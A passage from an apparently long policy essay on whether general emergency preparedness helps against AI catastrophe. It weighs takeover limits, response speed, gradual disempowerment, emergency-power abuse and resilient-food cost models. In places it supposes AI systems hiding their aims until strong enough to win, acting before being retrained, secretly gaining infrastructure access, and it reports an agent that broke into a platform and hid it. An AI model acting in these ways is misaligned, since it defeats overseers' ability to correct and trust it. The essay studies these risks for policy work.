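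More general arguments suggest that even a superintelligent AI would have limits. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* (Vermeer and Heitzenrater) cites earlier RAND work on limits that come from computational complexity, information theory and the difficulty of manipulating the physical world. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* points out that tiny measurement errors grow quickly in chaotic systems, so no amount of intelligence can predict some important things. A hostile AI might therefore be unable to predict how a frightened population would behave.

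A system subject to these limits could still win. A reader's comment on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that a capable AI would choose plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable. *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that small advantages in intelligence can produce disproportionately large gains, even when the system can't solve the hardest problems.

A better reply is that many dangerous systems would fall well short of overwhelming superiority. But preparedness can change the outcome only for hostile systems that are strong enough to defeat an unprepared society and not so strong that no preparation would matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of hostile systems were too weak to win, 40% were overwhelming and 20% were in between. If preparedness stopped half of those in between, the share of hostile systems that succeeded would fall from 60% to 50%. If only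 4% were in between, with 48% on either side, the share would fall from 52% to 50%.

The range could be narrow because a system that can plan, and expects to lose, might behave well until it is strong enough to win. But waiting is risky for the system if its developers might retrain or replace it. Some systems might also act early because they misjudge their chances, or because they aren't planning a takeover and are pursuing a task in a harmful way.

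### Damage that outruns the response

A government can stop a catastrophe from growing only if it notices the damage, decides what to do and acts while the damage can still be contained. If these steps take longer than the catastrophe itself, better supplies won't prevent the damage, though they might help the survivors.

A faster crisis centre would do almost nothing to limit an AI catastrophe that grows quickly enough. OpenAI's warning about the Medicare incident took nine days to reach the Australian prime minister's office. If an AI system's damage doubled every day, it would grow by a factor of 512 (2⁹) in that time, and a response within one day would limit the growth to a factor of two. If the damage doubled every hour, it would grow by a factor of about 17 million (2²⁴) even with a one-day response.

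Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observe that whether a catastrophe counts as fast depends partly on the response. Better technology and institutions can make an event manageable that would once have been over before anyone reacted. As an example of events too fast for people to interrupt, they mention sudden changes in share prices, which some researchers attributed to trading algorithms reacting to one another. However, they cite later work that traced most of these small crashes to single large orders. The example shows that machines can cause damage very quickly, but it is weaker evidence that the damage would spread from one machine to another.

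An AI catastrophe prepared in secret could leave responders as little time as a fast one. A system might spend months gaining access to power companies and military networks without doing visible damage, then use all that access in an afternoon. A crisis centre could respond only to that last, very short stage. Diseases with a long incubation period are dangerous for the same reason, because they can spread widely before they are detected.

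A slower course would leave time to respond, and its likelihood depends partly on how quickly AI improves. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, describes three ways AI could speed up its own development: better software, better chip designs and more chip production. AI will probably automate the faster processes earlier. If full automation of AI research comes soon, better software would probably drive most of the progress, and AI's abilities could rise sharply before institutions adjusted. Forethought expects a slower rise if automation comes later, which would give governments more warning and more time to use AI systems that people can still control.

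There may also be a limit on how explosive the growth could become. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers how long it takes to produce each generation of AI. If every generation were twice as capable as the one before and took half as long to build, starting at eight months, the build times (8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + …) would add up to 16 months, by which point capability would in theory be infinite. But training and testing must take some minimum time. If no generation could take less than a month, there would be four doublings in the first 15 months and one a month after that. Capability would still double 13 times in two years, making the systems about 8,000 times as capable on this invented scale. So a minimum build time would rule out infinite growth, but it might not give governments enough time.

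Evidence from 2026, including Australia's cyber warning and the Medicare case, suggests that harm done through software can happen faster than governments act. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) finds that technical progress is also outpacing government policy cycles. But we can infer little from this about how quickly a hostile system could gain control of factories, power stations or armies, because that would involve equipment, construction and people, all of which are slower than software. It is therefore more credible that a catastrophe would unfold slowly if it required physical control than if it mainly required access to computers.

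### Losing control without an emergency

A crisis response begins when somebody decides there is a crisis, which usually takes visible damage, such as deaths or a blackout, or an obvious breach of the rules. Some routes to existential catastrophe might involve neither.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and others, describes one route to such a catastrophe. Governments and companies currently need people. A state that depends on its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army has a reason to keep them reasonably content, even if its leaders would rather not. If AI systems could do the work, produce the revenue and fight the wars, that reason would weaken. People would then find it harder to influence institutions, even if no AI system disobeyed an instruction.

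A government might use AI to draft decisions on welfare claims. The drafts are good, so after a few years officials approve them without much checking. The government then lets most of those officials go, and a decade later nobody left can run the system or explain why it refuses a claim. Each step is legal and saves money, so a duty desk that takes reports of unexplained disruptions would have nothing to investigate.

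Nor is there an obvious point at which to raise the alarm. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between what AI systems can do and society's capacity to control them:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

They warn that neither quantity has an agreed scale, so the formula can't show when the gap has become dangerous. People might still have adequate control as the gap widens, and a gap that stays constant might already be unsafe. Officials have no measure of human influence comparable to the river height at which they can order an evacuation.

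A small group might also use AI to seize power. In the past, anyone who wanted to overthrow a government or rule without consent needed soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and some attempts failed because those people refused. AI systems that could do their jobs would remove much of that check. A government's crisis centre would be poorly placed to stop a seizure led by the head of that government, because it would be working for that person.

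Better warning might not prevent a concentration of power, because people who expect to benefit from one have no reason to respond to the warning. Forethought argues that extra time helps most with dangers that nearly everyone would want to prevent if they saw them coming. It ranks catastrophes such as pandemics first, followed by concentration of power, damage to people's ability to find out what is true, and the corruption of human values.

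People can lose influence without losing it permanently. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people might delegate a great deal to AI systems and still keep effective decision rights, replacements for those systems, and institutions that can change the arrangement. General preparedness can help preserve the replacements. A government that trains staff to run essential services by hand in case of a cyberattack also keeps the ability to stop using an AI system for other reasons. Exercises could reveal how much of that ability remains. If an agency switched off its AI systems for a day and couldn't pay anyone, it would have found a dependence that hadn't appeared in any incident report.

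Manual skills help, but only partly, because people can return to doing the work themselves only if voters, courts or legislators are able to insist on it. A seizure of power might also become an emergency late in the process, for example when a government cancels an election, and backup communications could then help its opponents organise. But strong courts and free elections would probably matter more than any measure emergency managers could take.

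### Will there be time to prepare?

Even an effective preparedness programme would not help if an AI catastrophe happened before the programme was in place. Some forecasts of advanced AI imply that governments have about a year to prepare, while others imply they have decades.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long worked on AI risk, is near the fast end of the range of forecasts. It would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away. Krueger (2026), who works at the University of Montreal's Mila Lab, wrote in January 2026 that he expects AI to surpass human intelligence in every area in roughly five years, or around 2031, unless the world changes course.

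Forethought compares scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, but doesn't estimate how likely each is. The table adds Krueger's date and shows what a government that started at the end of 2026 could finish by each date. The times are rough judgements based on the programmes described earlier.

| Measure | Time needed | By end of 2027 | By 2031 | By 2035 | By 2045 |
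|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named lead, contact lists and a duty desk that never closes | Months | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Legal powers to shut down AI systems, and an exercise to test them | One to three years | Perhaps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Volunteer reserve and backup radio network | A few years | No | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Reform of the whole emergency system | Five to ten years | No | No | Probably | Yes |
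| Shelters for most people, and much higher public trust | Decades | No | No | No | Perhaps |

These times apply only if governments keep trying. A budget crisis or a change of government could move any row a column or two to the right.

In the fast scenario, governments would have less time to prepare, and the catastrophe would also move faster. Forethought expects the world of 2027 to look much like today's, with limited use of AI in government and no binding international agreements on the most powerful systems. It also expects rapid progress that might give one company or government a decisive advantage. In a 2035 scenario, officials would have had years to get used to AI and learn from its failures.

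General preparedness is also more likely to be needed if superintelligent AI arrives later. Forethought suggests that the years before it arrives may be unusually dangerous, because weaker AI systems could make engineered pandemics more likely and great powers might fight over who gets ahead. If the chance of a global catastrophe in those years were 0.5% a year, it would be about 4.4% over nine years and about 9.1% over 19. A general programme would have time to be in place for most of the 19 years, and could help with catastrophes that AI didn't cause directly.

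Given the time limit, governments could start with measures that take only months, such as setting up a duty desk and a list of specialists. These would be ready under almost any forecast and would still be useful if AI arrived later than expected. Cibralic and colleagues think governments are unlikely to manage the risks of transformative AI in time if they act alone, and they use interviews and five tabletop exercises to examine how businesses and civil society could fill some of the gaps. For example, an electricity company can practise running its network without outside software before any law requires it to.

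A dangerous system might also appear some time after AI research is automated, so 2027 isn't necessarily the deadline even in the fast scenario, but a government can't count on the extra time. Under the fast forecasts, it could improve coordination and perhaps add a few legal powers. Most physical backups, and the food reserves that would make a long shutdown bearable, are feasible only under the slower forecasts.

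### Is resilience beside the point?

Some researchers think these limits leave resilience with almost no value. In a survey of more than 200 people about how individuals and societies could become resilient in an age of AI, Krueger objected that the questions seemed to assume people would still exist. He thinks extinction could be more likely than not, either quickly through a rogue system or gradually through disempowerment. In his view, "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct", and the main thing to do now is ban the development of more powerful AI internationally.

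Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI reach a similar conclusion in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the book's website, argues that physics permits minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, never sleep and can copy themselves. At 10,000 times human speed, a system would do about 27 years of thinking in a day. Strong superiority in only one or two respects might give it a decisive advantage, since human groups have often overwhelmed others with fairly small leads in technology or strategy. If that is right, the agency and speed limits apply together, and a government couldn't win a conflict with such a system even if it had prepared for one.

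Krueger's argument is stronger against some kinds of resilience than others. The survey questions were mainly about people's cognitive, emotional and social capacities, which would be useless after extinction. But a measure that makes leaders more willing to shut down a dangerous system is an attempt to prevent extinction. Krueger allows that measures other than a ban may reduce the risk, though not to an acceptable level, so he can accept that general preparedness could do some good.

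Others expect most of the danger to come from failures that people can survive and learn from. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject scenarios of very rapid AI progress. They think AI will take decades to transform society, as electricity did, and that policy should concentrate on resilience. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) recommends that individuals, companies and governments prepare for "normal AI accidents". Jackson's argument is about national competitiveness, and he suggests that even a modest advantage in resilience could become decisive over time. That supports resilience as economic policy, but someone worried about extinction would need a further reason to think it helps in the worst cases.

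Vermeer takes an intermediate position. He considers extinction by AI possible but very difficult to bring about, and he opposes stopping AI development because people value its benefits highly. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and research on AI safety. Most of these measures target specific hazards, so a person can reject Krueger's conclusion without favouring general preparedness.

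Much of the disagreement is about facts.

| Factual question | Answer that leaves preparedness little to do | Answer that leaves it more to do |
|---|---|---|
| How capable will a system be when it first acts against people? | Too capable for any society to resist | Dangerous, but within reach of a good response |
| How quickly can it turn intelligence into physical power? | Within days, perhaps by means nobody foresaw | Slowly, because it needs factories, electricity and human help |
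| Will people see smaller failures first? | No, because systems will hide their aims until they can win | Yes, and institutions will learn from them |
| Will the loss of control look like an emergency? | No, because it will be gradual or the state will lead it | Yes, with visible damage while people can still act |
| When will such systems exist? | Within about five years | In 2035 or later |

The answers tend to go together. Someone who expects rapid, software-driven progress will probably also expect an early date, few warnings and a large gap in ability. But other combinations are possible. Gradual disempowerment could take decades and still leave emergency managers little to do, whereas they could do a great deal about a blackout caused by a clumsy AI system next year.

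Some of these questions may become easier to answer before a catastrophe. If AI systems repeatedly cause moderate harm and governments contain it, that would be evidence that preparedness matters in a wide range of cases. It would still be weak evidence about the most capable systems, because people would not have caught a system that was waiting until it could win.

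## Could preparing for catastrophes increase the danger?

Preparedness could be worse than doing nothing if it makes a catastrophe more likely. People who feel protected might take more risks, leaders might abuse emergency powers, and a rival country might mistake shelters for preparations to attack. Crisis systems that rely on AI might fail when AI causes the crisis. A few people who care most about reducing suffering also doubt that averting catastrophes is always good.

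### Moral hazard

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone or something else will absorb part of the loss. Some of the clearest evidence comes from levees, the raised banks that keep rivers off their flood plains. *A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) compared places that gained a levee with places without one. New levees increased the rate of house building by more than 50%. The effect faded, but some of it lasted for decades.

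The levees may still have been worthwhile, since one reason to protect land is to let people use it. Suppose 100 houses face a 2% chance of flooding each year, and a levee cuts the chance to 1%. The expected number of flooded houses falls from 2 a year to 1. If builders then add 50 houses, it rises to 1.5, which is still lower than before the levee. But a flood that overtops the levee now reaches 150 houses instead of 100. UC Davis' *Behind the Levee* reports a similarly mixed result on the Mississippi, where levees prevented $51 million of damage a year in one district but increased the risk for a third of the homes behind them. This tradeoff is worse for existential risk, where the most extreme losses matter more than the average.

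Seat belts are a less worrying example. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American car safety rules had saved few lives overall, because protected drivers drove more dangerously and killed more pedestrians. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav later studied state seat belt laws and found that belts reduced total deaths, with no clear sign that drivers had become more reckless. People don't always take more risks when they are protected, and when they do, the added risk can be too small to cancel the benefit.

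The more a measure reduces the harm from a catastrophe, the larger the response needed to cancel its benefit. If it halves the harm, the catastrophe has to become twice as likely. In the earlier worked example, AI had a 0.1 chance of causing a catastrophe. If preparedness made that catastrophe 5% less likely to end in extinction, raising the chance of the catastrophe to just over 0.105 would cancel the gain. Moral hazard is therefore a more serious objection to preparedness for AI, where the benefit may be small, than to preparedness for a famine.

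AI developers probably wouldn't relax much because a government had stored grain. They are competing with one another, and they would bear only a small share of the damage from a global catastrophe, so fear of a catastrophe restrains them less than fear of a crash restrains a driver. Governments are a more plausible concern. An official who believes the country could contain an accident might let a company release a risky model or postpone a safety law. Opponents of regulation could also present resilience as a substitute for it. The temptation would be strongest with a hazard-specific measure such as an off switch, because it seems to make dangerous experiments safe. Nobody has measured any of these effects, but governments could limit them by refusing to treat untested emergency capacity as a reason to allow a dangerous system.

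Preparing might instead make people take a danger more seriously. *Preparing for the apocalypse might help prevent it*, an online post, argues that people dismiss warnings about AI partly because those who give them carry on as normal. If they learned to live without electricity or supply chains, the effort would show that they were sincere. The post acknowledges that this could backfire, since many people associate such preparations with conspiracy theories. A sceptical reply says that AI will probably either not be very dangerous or be lethal regardless of preparation. It adds that the best personal preparation might be to get rich by investing in AI, which would increase the risk for everyone else.

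These are opinions, but one historical case offers some evidence. In 1980 the British government published *Protect and Survive*, a booklet that told households how to build a fallout shelter from doors and bags of earth. The historian E. P. Thompson answered with a pamphlet called *Protest and Survive*, and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament grew rapidly over the next few years. NATO's plan to station new missiles in Europe probably contributed more to that growth than the booklet did. Still, the official advice doesn't seem to have made the British public complacent about nuclear war.

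### Emergency powers

About nine in ten national constitutions let a government declare a state of emergency, which usually gives the executive more power and citizens fewer rights. Some leaders have used natural disasters to entrench themselves. After a hurricane struck the Dominican Republic, Rafael Trujillo declared martial law, imposed emergency taxes and went on to rule for about 30 years. Many governments also used COVID-19 as a pretext to restrict the media, according to *This Time is Different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022).

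The two economists also examined whether strong emergency powers save lives. They scored constitutions from 0 to 1 on six features. Three concern how easily a government can declare an emergency: who may declare one, who must approve it, and which events justify it. The other three concern whether the government may then dissolve parliament, suspend rights, or seize property and censor the media. They compared deaths in natural disasters from 1990 to 2011, using up to 1,511 yearly observations from 122 countries. They controlled for the number of people each disaster affected and for conditions such as income, population and type of government.

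Countries whose constitutions gave the executive more power had more deaths, and the power to suspend rights accounted for most of the link. How easily a government could declare an emergency had no clear overall link with deaths. In serious disasters, governments with stronger powers also committed more rights violations, such as torture and political imprisonment.

The pattern was much the same whether or not a government had declared an emergency, so we can't conclude that emergency powers cause deaths. Badly governed countries may simply be more likely to have such constitutions. But the results don't support the usual justification for these powers, which is that leaders need to suspend rights to save lives.

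Governments also break the emergency rules they have. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali 2022) identified 115 unlawful declarations among 853, or about 13%. Autocracies were more likely than democracies to break the law, and there were more violations after political turmoil than after natural disasters. But *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2026) found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely among democracies, and that a stronger rule of law was associated with a higher risk of them. Even a country with a good legal record can't assume that its government will follow the rules in a crisis.

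Requiring extra approval doesn't always help either. Declarations were more likely to be unlawful where a second chamber of parliament had to agree, perhaps because a government in a hurry had one more requirement to skip. A count of unlawful declarations is only a rough measure of abuse, since skipping a vote is less harmful than jailing the opposition.

Two versions of a study of 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 address the longer-term danger. *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019) estimated that democracies were 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. *Autocratization by Decree* put the figure at 75%. If the chance of erosion were normally 4% a year, a state of emergency would raise it to 6.4% or 7% on these estimates. As the first title suggests, a state of emergency may be a symptom of a democracy already in trouble as well as a cause of its decline.

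The risk to democracy seems to depend on the type of emergency. Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions*, which covers established democracies between 1973 and 2018, found no link between democratic decline and emergencies declared after natural disasters, but did find one for emergencies that followed domestic man-made events. An AI catastrophe would be man-made, and people would probably argue about who had caused it, so it might resemble the more dangerous type.

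Peltz also found that abuse was less likely where the high court was independent, where opposition parties could investigate the government, and where the emergency law was well designed. One design failure is in the United States, where a 1983 Supreme Court ruling means that Congress in practice needs a two-thirds majority to end an emergency that the president wants to keep. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) counts about as many emergency orders in the first year of President Trump's second term as any recent predecessor issued in four or eight years in office. The count leaves out orders under the law that presidents use for sanctions, and it comes from the environmental law organisation where Diamond works. Courts have still stopped some measures, including tariffs imposed under emergency authority, which the Supreme Court struck down in February 2026.

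If a state of emergency expires unless legislators renew it, a leader who wants to extend it has to persuade them. An article on Notice & Comment, a blog about administrative law, proposes a test for emergency measures. Its conditions include clear expiry dates, active courts, open procedures and strong checks and balances. The test is meant only for stable democracies that already have these institutions, so it leaves out many of the countries where abuse is most likely.

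Leaving emergency powers out of the law wouldn't solve the problem. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that many governments used executive decrees instead of formally declaring an emergency. Writing narrow powers into law in advance is probably safer than letting a leader invent broad ones during a crisis.

This matters more if the feared catastrophe is itself a seizure of power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes a hypothetical head of state with exclusive access to advanced AI who secretly launches a cyberattack on the country's own infrastructure, blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers, making the emergency system part of the coup. A president could similarly abuse a power to shut down data centres by switching off everyone else's AI systems and keeping the government's own running.

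Even a small chance of permanent dictatorship could outweigh a large benefit. In the worked example, a 5% cut in the AI risk lowered the chance of existential catastrophe by 0.002, or 1 in 500. A shutdown law that achieved this but also added a 1-in-500 chance of permanent dictatorship would not reduce existential risk overall. Legislators could reduce that added chance without slowing the response by letting an official order a shutdown at once, requiring a court or parliament to confirm the order within days, and applying the law to the government's own systems too.

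### Would preparation provoke an attack?

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each tried to deter a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate. If one side could protect most of its people, it would have less to fear from retaliation. The other side might then suspect that the protected side was preparing to strike first, and might build more missiles or attack early in a crisis.

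The strategist Herman Kahn argued for civil defence in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He thought a war that killed 20 million Americans would be terrible but much better than one that killed 100 million, and that shelters and evacuation could make the difference. He also thought these measures would make American threats more believable, because an enemy would see that the country could survive carrying them out. His critics feared that leaders who expected their country to recover would take greater risks.

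American officials had the same worry about the Soviet Union, which spent far more on civil defence. In 1978 an American intelligence assessment judged that the Soviet programme would save many lives but wouldn't embolden Soviet leaders to run a higher risk of nuclear attack, since they could not be confident that it would work well enough. This is weak evidence about how leaders would behave if a programme could protect most of their population, because neither superpower ever had one.

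Switzerland built shelter places for roughly its whole population, and Finland for most of its own, without alarming their neighbours. Neither had nuclear weapons, so nobody could mistake the shelters for part of a plan to strike first. Shelters are therefore more likely to provoke a rival when the country building them can also attack. A sudden programme during a crisis would look more threatening than one that grows slowly as new housing is built.

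The same reasoning could apply to countries competing over AI. A government that prepared its power grid and networks to run while disconnected from the rest of the world might seem to be planning a large cyberattack. But such preparations also help after storms and accidents, which makes them easier to explain than a sudden evacuation of cities. Governments could reduce suspicion further by announcing their plans and holding some joint exercises.

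### Crisis systems that depend on AI

Systems meant for emergencies can fail along with everything else. In October 2021, a mistake during maintenance disconnected Facebook from the internet for about six hours and disabled internal tools that engineers needed to find and repair the fault. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers and disrupted some American emergency call centres.

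An emergency centre that used AI to sort warnings, translate messages and direct supplies could have a similar problem. The AI might work well in floods for years, but then officials might have to shut down the data centre it runs on, or stop trusting it because a hostile system had gained access to it. Its record in floods would be little evidence of how well the centre would cope in that situation. Staff might also have lost the skills to do the work themselves.

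Dependence on AI would make a shutdown harder to order. If the rescue effort relied on the AI systems that officials had to switch off, expected deaths from the shutdown in the earlier example might rise from 200,000 to 1 million. Leaders would then need to see more than a 4% chance that the danger was real, instead of 0.8%, to justify a shutdown.

Keeping AI out of emergency management altogether would also be risky, since people may respond too slowly to attacks that take only hours. It is more practical to use AI where it helps, keep a slower method that works without it, and test that method in exercises with the AI switched off. Using several suppliers may also help. Forethought recommends this for military AI, to make a coup harder, but warns that systems could share vulnerabilities if one developer's AI had designed most of them.

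### Is averting a catastrophe always good?

The objections so far assume that fewer catastrophes would be better. Brian Tomasik questioned this in *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013). He considers pure negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering matters. If humanity settles space, it might create enormous numbers of suffering animals or digital minds. On this view, extinction would at least prevent that suffering.

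Tomasik nevertheless argued in 2013 that negative utilitarians might have reason to oppose catastrophes. He thought most catastrophes would leave survivors but make war more likely. Countries at war might race to build advanced AI without much care or compromise, and he thought the result could involve much more suffering than a cautious, cooperative future.

His reasoning can be put as an inequality. Let x be the chance that a catastrophe causes extinction, and let w be the proportion by which it increases future suffering if people survive. If extinction ends all future suffering, the catastrophe increases expected suffering when

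(1 − x)(1 + w) > 1

Suppose w is 5%. If x is 1%, the result is 0.99 × 1.05, or about 1.04, so the catastrophe makes things worse even for a negative utilitarian. If x is 10%, the result is 0.945, and the conclusion reverses.

In July 2015 Tomasik added a note that he had become less hopeful about his argument, in effect because he had raised his estimate of x. He thought some dangers, such as malicious biotechnology, had a significant chance of causing complete extinction compared with their chance of causing only disorder. He no longer supported work to reduce existential risks other than AI, which he treated differently because an AI system that killed everyone would probably still settle space and could spread suffering there.

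Even the original argument covered only prevention. Tomasik pointed out that shelters and other recovery measures don't prevent the disorder that follows a catastrophe, but do keep people alive to settle space later. He also thought they might encourage risk-taking. He made a possible exception for measures that substantially help keep society stable after damage well short of extinction. That exception could cover food reserves and working communications, but would not cover a sealed refuge.

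Few people accept pure negative utilitarianism, and anyone who thinks good lives have value can reject the inference that extinction would be good because it would prevent future suffering. Tomasik himself wrote that nobody should ever support catastrophes, even if the calculation favoured them, because so many others care deeply about preventing them. He preferred work on cooperation, which people with very different values can support.

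### Which measures need safeguards?

Food reserves, exercises and a named lead have little downside because they give nobody new power over citizens, don't threaten other countries and can work without AI. This is true of the named lead only if that person coordinates agencies under existing law.

| Measure | How it could backfire | What would limit the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Little downside** | | |
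| Food stocks | People might rely on them too much | Publish how long they would last |
| Exercises | An easy exercise could create false confidence | Publish the failures and test again |
| Named lead | The role could grow into one with special powers | Define it as coordination only |
| Duty desk and backup radio | False alarms, or dependence on AI | Check reports, and keep a manual method |
| **Needs safeguards** | | |
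| Emergency powers | A leader could use them to stay in office | Automatic expiry, court review, and no power to dissolve parliament |
| Power to shut down AI systems | A leader could disable opponents' systems | Quick outside confirmation, and rules that also cover government systems |
| AI tools in crisis centres | They could fail or mislead staff in an AI crisis | Regular exercises without them |
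| Mass shelters in a nuclear-armed country | A rival could see them as preparation for a first strike | Gradual building and open plans |

Governments can start on the first group immediately. They should also draft the emergency laws before a crisis, when legislators have time to debate their limits.

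## Is general preparedness a better use of effort than work on AI risk itself?

Even a harmless measure takes money and staff that could go towards making AI safer. Two studies by the same team compare these options quantitatively, and the later one strongly favours preparing for a famine.

### Resilient foods or AI safety?

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways to spend an extra dollar by how much each would raise the expected value of humanity's long-term future. One is planning and research on resilient foods, which people could produce with little sunlight. The other is research on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every human task at least as well as people.

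They used a Monte Carlo model, in which a computer picks a random value for each uncertain input from a plausible range, calculates the result, and repeats this up to 32,000 times. One version combines Denkenberger's estimates with a survey of researchers, and the other uses the estimates of Anders Sandberg, another of the paper's authors. The table gives average inputs for the food side.

| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
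|---|---|---|
| Cost of planning and research | $80 million | $40 million |
| Years the work stays useful | 20 | About 75 |
| Yearly chance of nuclear war between the US and Russia | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Share of humanity's potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss the programme would prevent | 30% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of a sudden 10% fall in world food production | 3% | 0.9% |
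| Share of humanity's potential lost in such a shortfall | 13% | 0.03% |

Multiplying the survey averages for nuclear war gives 0.006 × 20 × 0.42 × 0.30, or about 1.5% of humanity's potential. This is the benefit of spending roughly $100 million, the amount the survey asked about, and it excludes any benefit in smaller food shortages.

The AI side of the comparison starts from an average existential risk of about 5.4%. It assumes that about 500 people will be working on safety when dangerous systems appear, and that doubling their work would avert 3% of the bad outcomes. An extra researcher costs $6 million over a career and adds 2.3 people to the eventual total. On these averages, $100 million would pay for about 17 researchers and save about 0.017% of humanity's potential. Multiplying averages exaggerates the gap between the two options, though, because the full simulation includes rare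 cases in which AI safety research is extremely valuable, and these raise the average value of that research.

The next table gives the simulated results. A ratio of 6 means that a dollar for food does six times as much good as a dollar for AI safety, assuming AI safety has already received $3 billion. The confidence is the share of simulated cases in which a dollar for food does more good.

| Dollar spent on food | Survey ratio | Confidence | Sandberg's ratio | Confidence |
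|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next dollar now | 400 | 98% | 100 | 99% |
| Average over the programme | 20 | 92% | 10 | 97% |
| 100-millionth dollar | 6 | 84% | 3 | 93% |

The estimated benefit per dollar is so high for early spending because the team assumed that each doubling of total spending adds the same benefit. Under that assumption, a dollar spent when the total is $1 million does 100 times as much good as one spent when it is $100 million. By 2022, people had spent less than $1 million on preparing resilient foods for a catastrophe.

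### How far can we trust the result?

The confidence figures cover only uncertainty within the model. Denkenberger and colleagues warn that there is more uncertainty about the model itself and about whether anyone can predict effects on the distant future.

The survey adds little certainty. The team sent it to 32 researchers and eight replied, including two of the paper's authors. Four of the eight were affiliated with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies resilient foods and ran the survey. The questions also presupposed that the research would do some good. The two versions reach the same conclusion even though the survey's average for the damage from a 10% food shortfall, one of the main reasons for that conclusion, is more than 400 times Sandberg's.

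Denkenberger and colleagues call their result robust because AI safety came out ahead only after they made three inputs pessimistic in one version and five in the other. But they changed only the food inputs, such as the chance of nuclear war, and left the AI inputs fixed. They also tested only the next dollar. Food's lead over AI safety is much smaller for the 100-millionth dollar, so smaller changes would reverse it.

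The team also had a stake in the answer. Denkenberger and Ross Tieman, also on the team, were at ALLFED, which had done nearly all the existing work and would be an obvious recipient of new money. Two of the four authors had also published on AGI safety. The paper discusses these biases. ALLFED's summary of it is less cautious and concludes that resilient foods should be a top priority.

Three experts reviewed the paper for *The Unjournal*, which publishes evaluations of research, and rated it 40, 80 and 65 out of 100. The lowest rating came from Bates (2023), a cost-effectiveness analyst, in *Evaluation 1 of "Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes"*. His main objection was that the study never compares either option with doing nothing, so a mediocre case for resilient foods could look excellent beside a very poor case for AI safety. He also described Sandberg's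 version as a survey of one person.

Bates also argued that if inventing a food takes $86 million, the first dollar is worth nothing until somebody spends the rest. The team replied, in a response posted with the reviews and the preprint of *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*, that early research is cheap and raises the chance of success. That seems right for research and for telling governments what is possible, but less so for building a pilot factory. Bates called it "prima facie absurd" that $86 million could remove about 40% of the harm from a full-scale nuclear war. The team agreed that its cost estimate was probably too low and has since raised it. If the programme cost five times as much, its average ratio would be one-fifth as large.

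### Reworking the comparison for 2026

The model's estimate of AI risk was low even when the paper came out. The team put total existential risk at an average of 16%, in line with Toby Ord's estimate, but attributed 26% of it to AI. Ord put the AI risk at 10%, which is about 60% of the total. Michael Dickens, who reviewed neglected AI work for Rethink Priorities, thinks most people in the field would put the risk from AI at 10 to 100 times that from everything else combined, which would make AI's share at least 91%.

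AI has also changed since 2022, when the paper used GPT-3's writing and coding as its example of recent progress. According to Reuters' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefense effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, during a test in July 2026 and tried to hide its actions. OpenAI said its next model, Astra, can at times try to evade human monitoring. Events like these are a reason to raise the estimated risk and to expect AGI sooner.

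In this model, food research is also less valuable if AGI arrives earlier. Denkenberger and colleagues reason that AGI would end the research's usefulness, either by destroying humanity or by providing much better technology for surviving a famine.

If the AI risk were twice as high, at about 11%, a dollar spent on AI safety would do twice as much good. If AGI also arrived in five years, food research would stay useful for only five years, instead of 20 in the survey version and 75 in Sandberg's, which would divide its value by 4 and 15 respectively. Together, these changes would reduce the value of food research relative to AI safety by a factor of 8 in the survey version and 30 in Sandberg's.

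| Dollar spent on food | Reworked survey ratio | Reworked Sandberg ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Next dollar now | 50 | 3.3 |
| Average over the programme | 2.5 | 0.33 |
| 100-millionth dollar | 0.75 | 0.1 |

In both versions, the next dollar is still better spent on food than on AI safety. The programme as a whole is now a worse use of money than AI safety on Sandberg's figures, and its last dollars are a worse use in both versions.

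Growth in the AI safety field, which Forethought describes as rapid, would push the ratios back up. If the field had 2,000 people instead of 500 when dangerous systems appeared, each extra researcher would do a quarter as much good in this model, and every ratio in the table would quadruple. But the ratios would fall by more than two-thirds if doubling the research averted 10% of bad outcomes instead of 3%. Nobody has measured this percentage, and 10% is within the paper's range. The model gives a decent argument for spending a few million dollars on neglected food research, but a donor can't use it to decide how to divide a billion dollars.

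### From food to general preparedness

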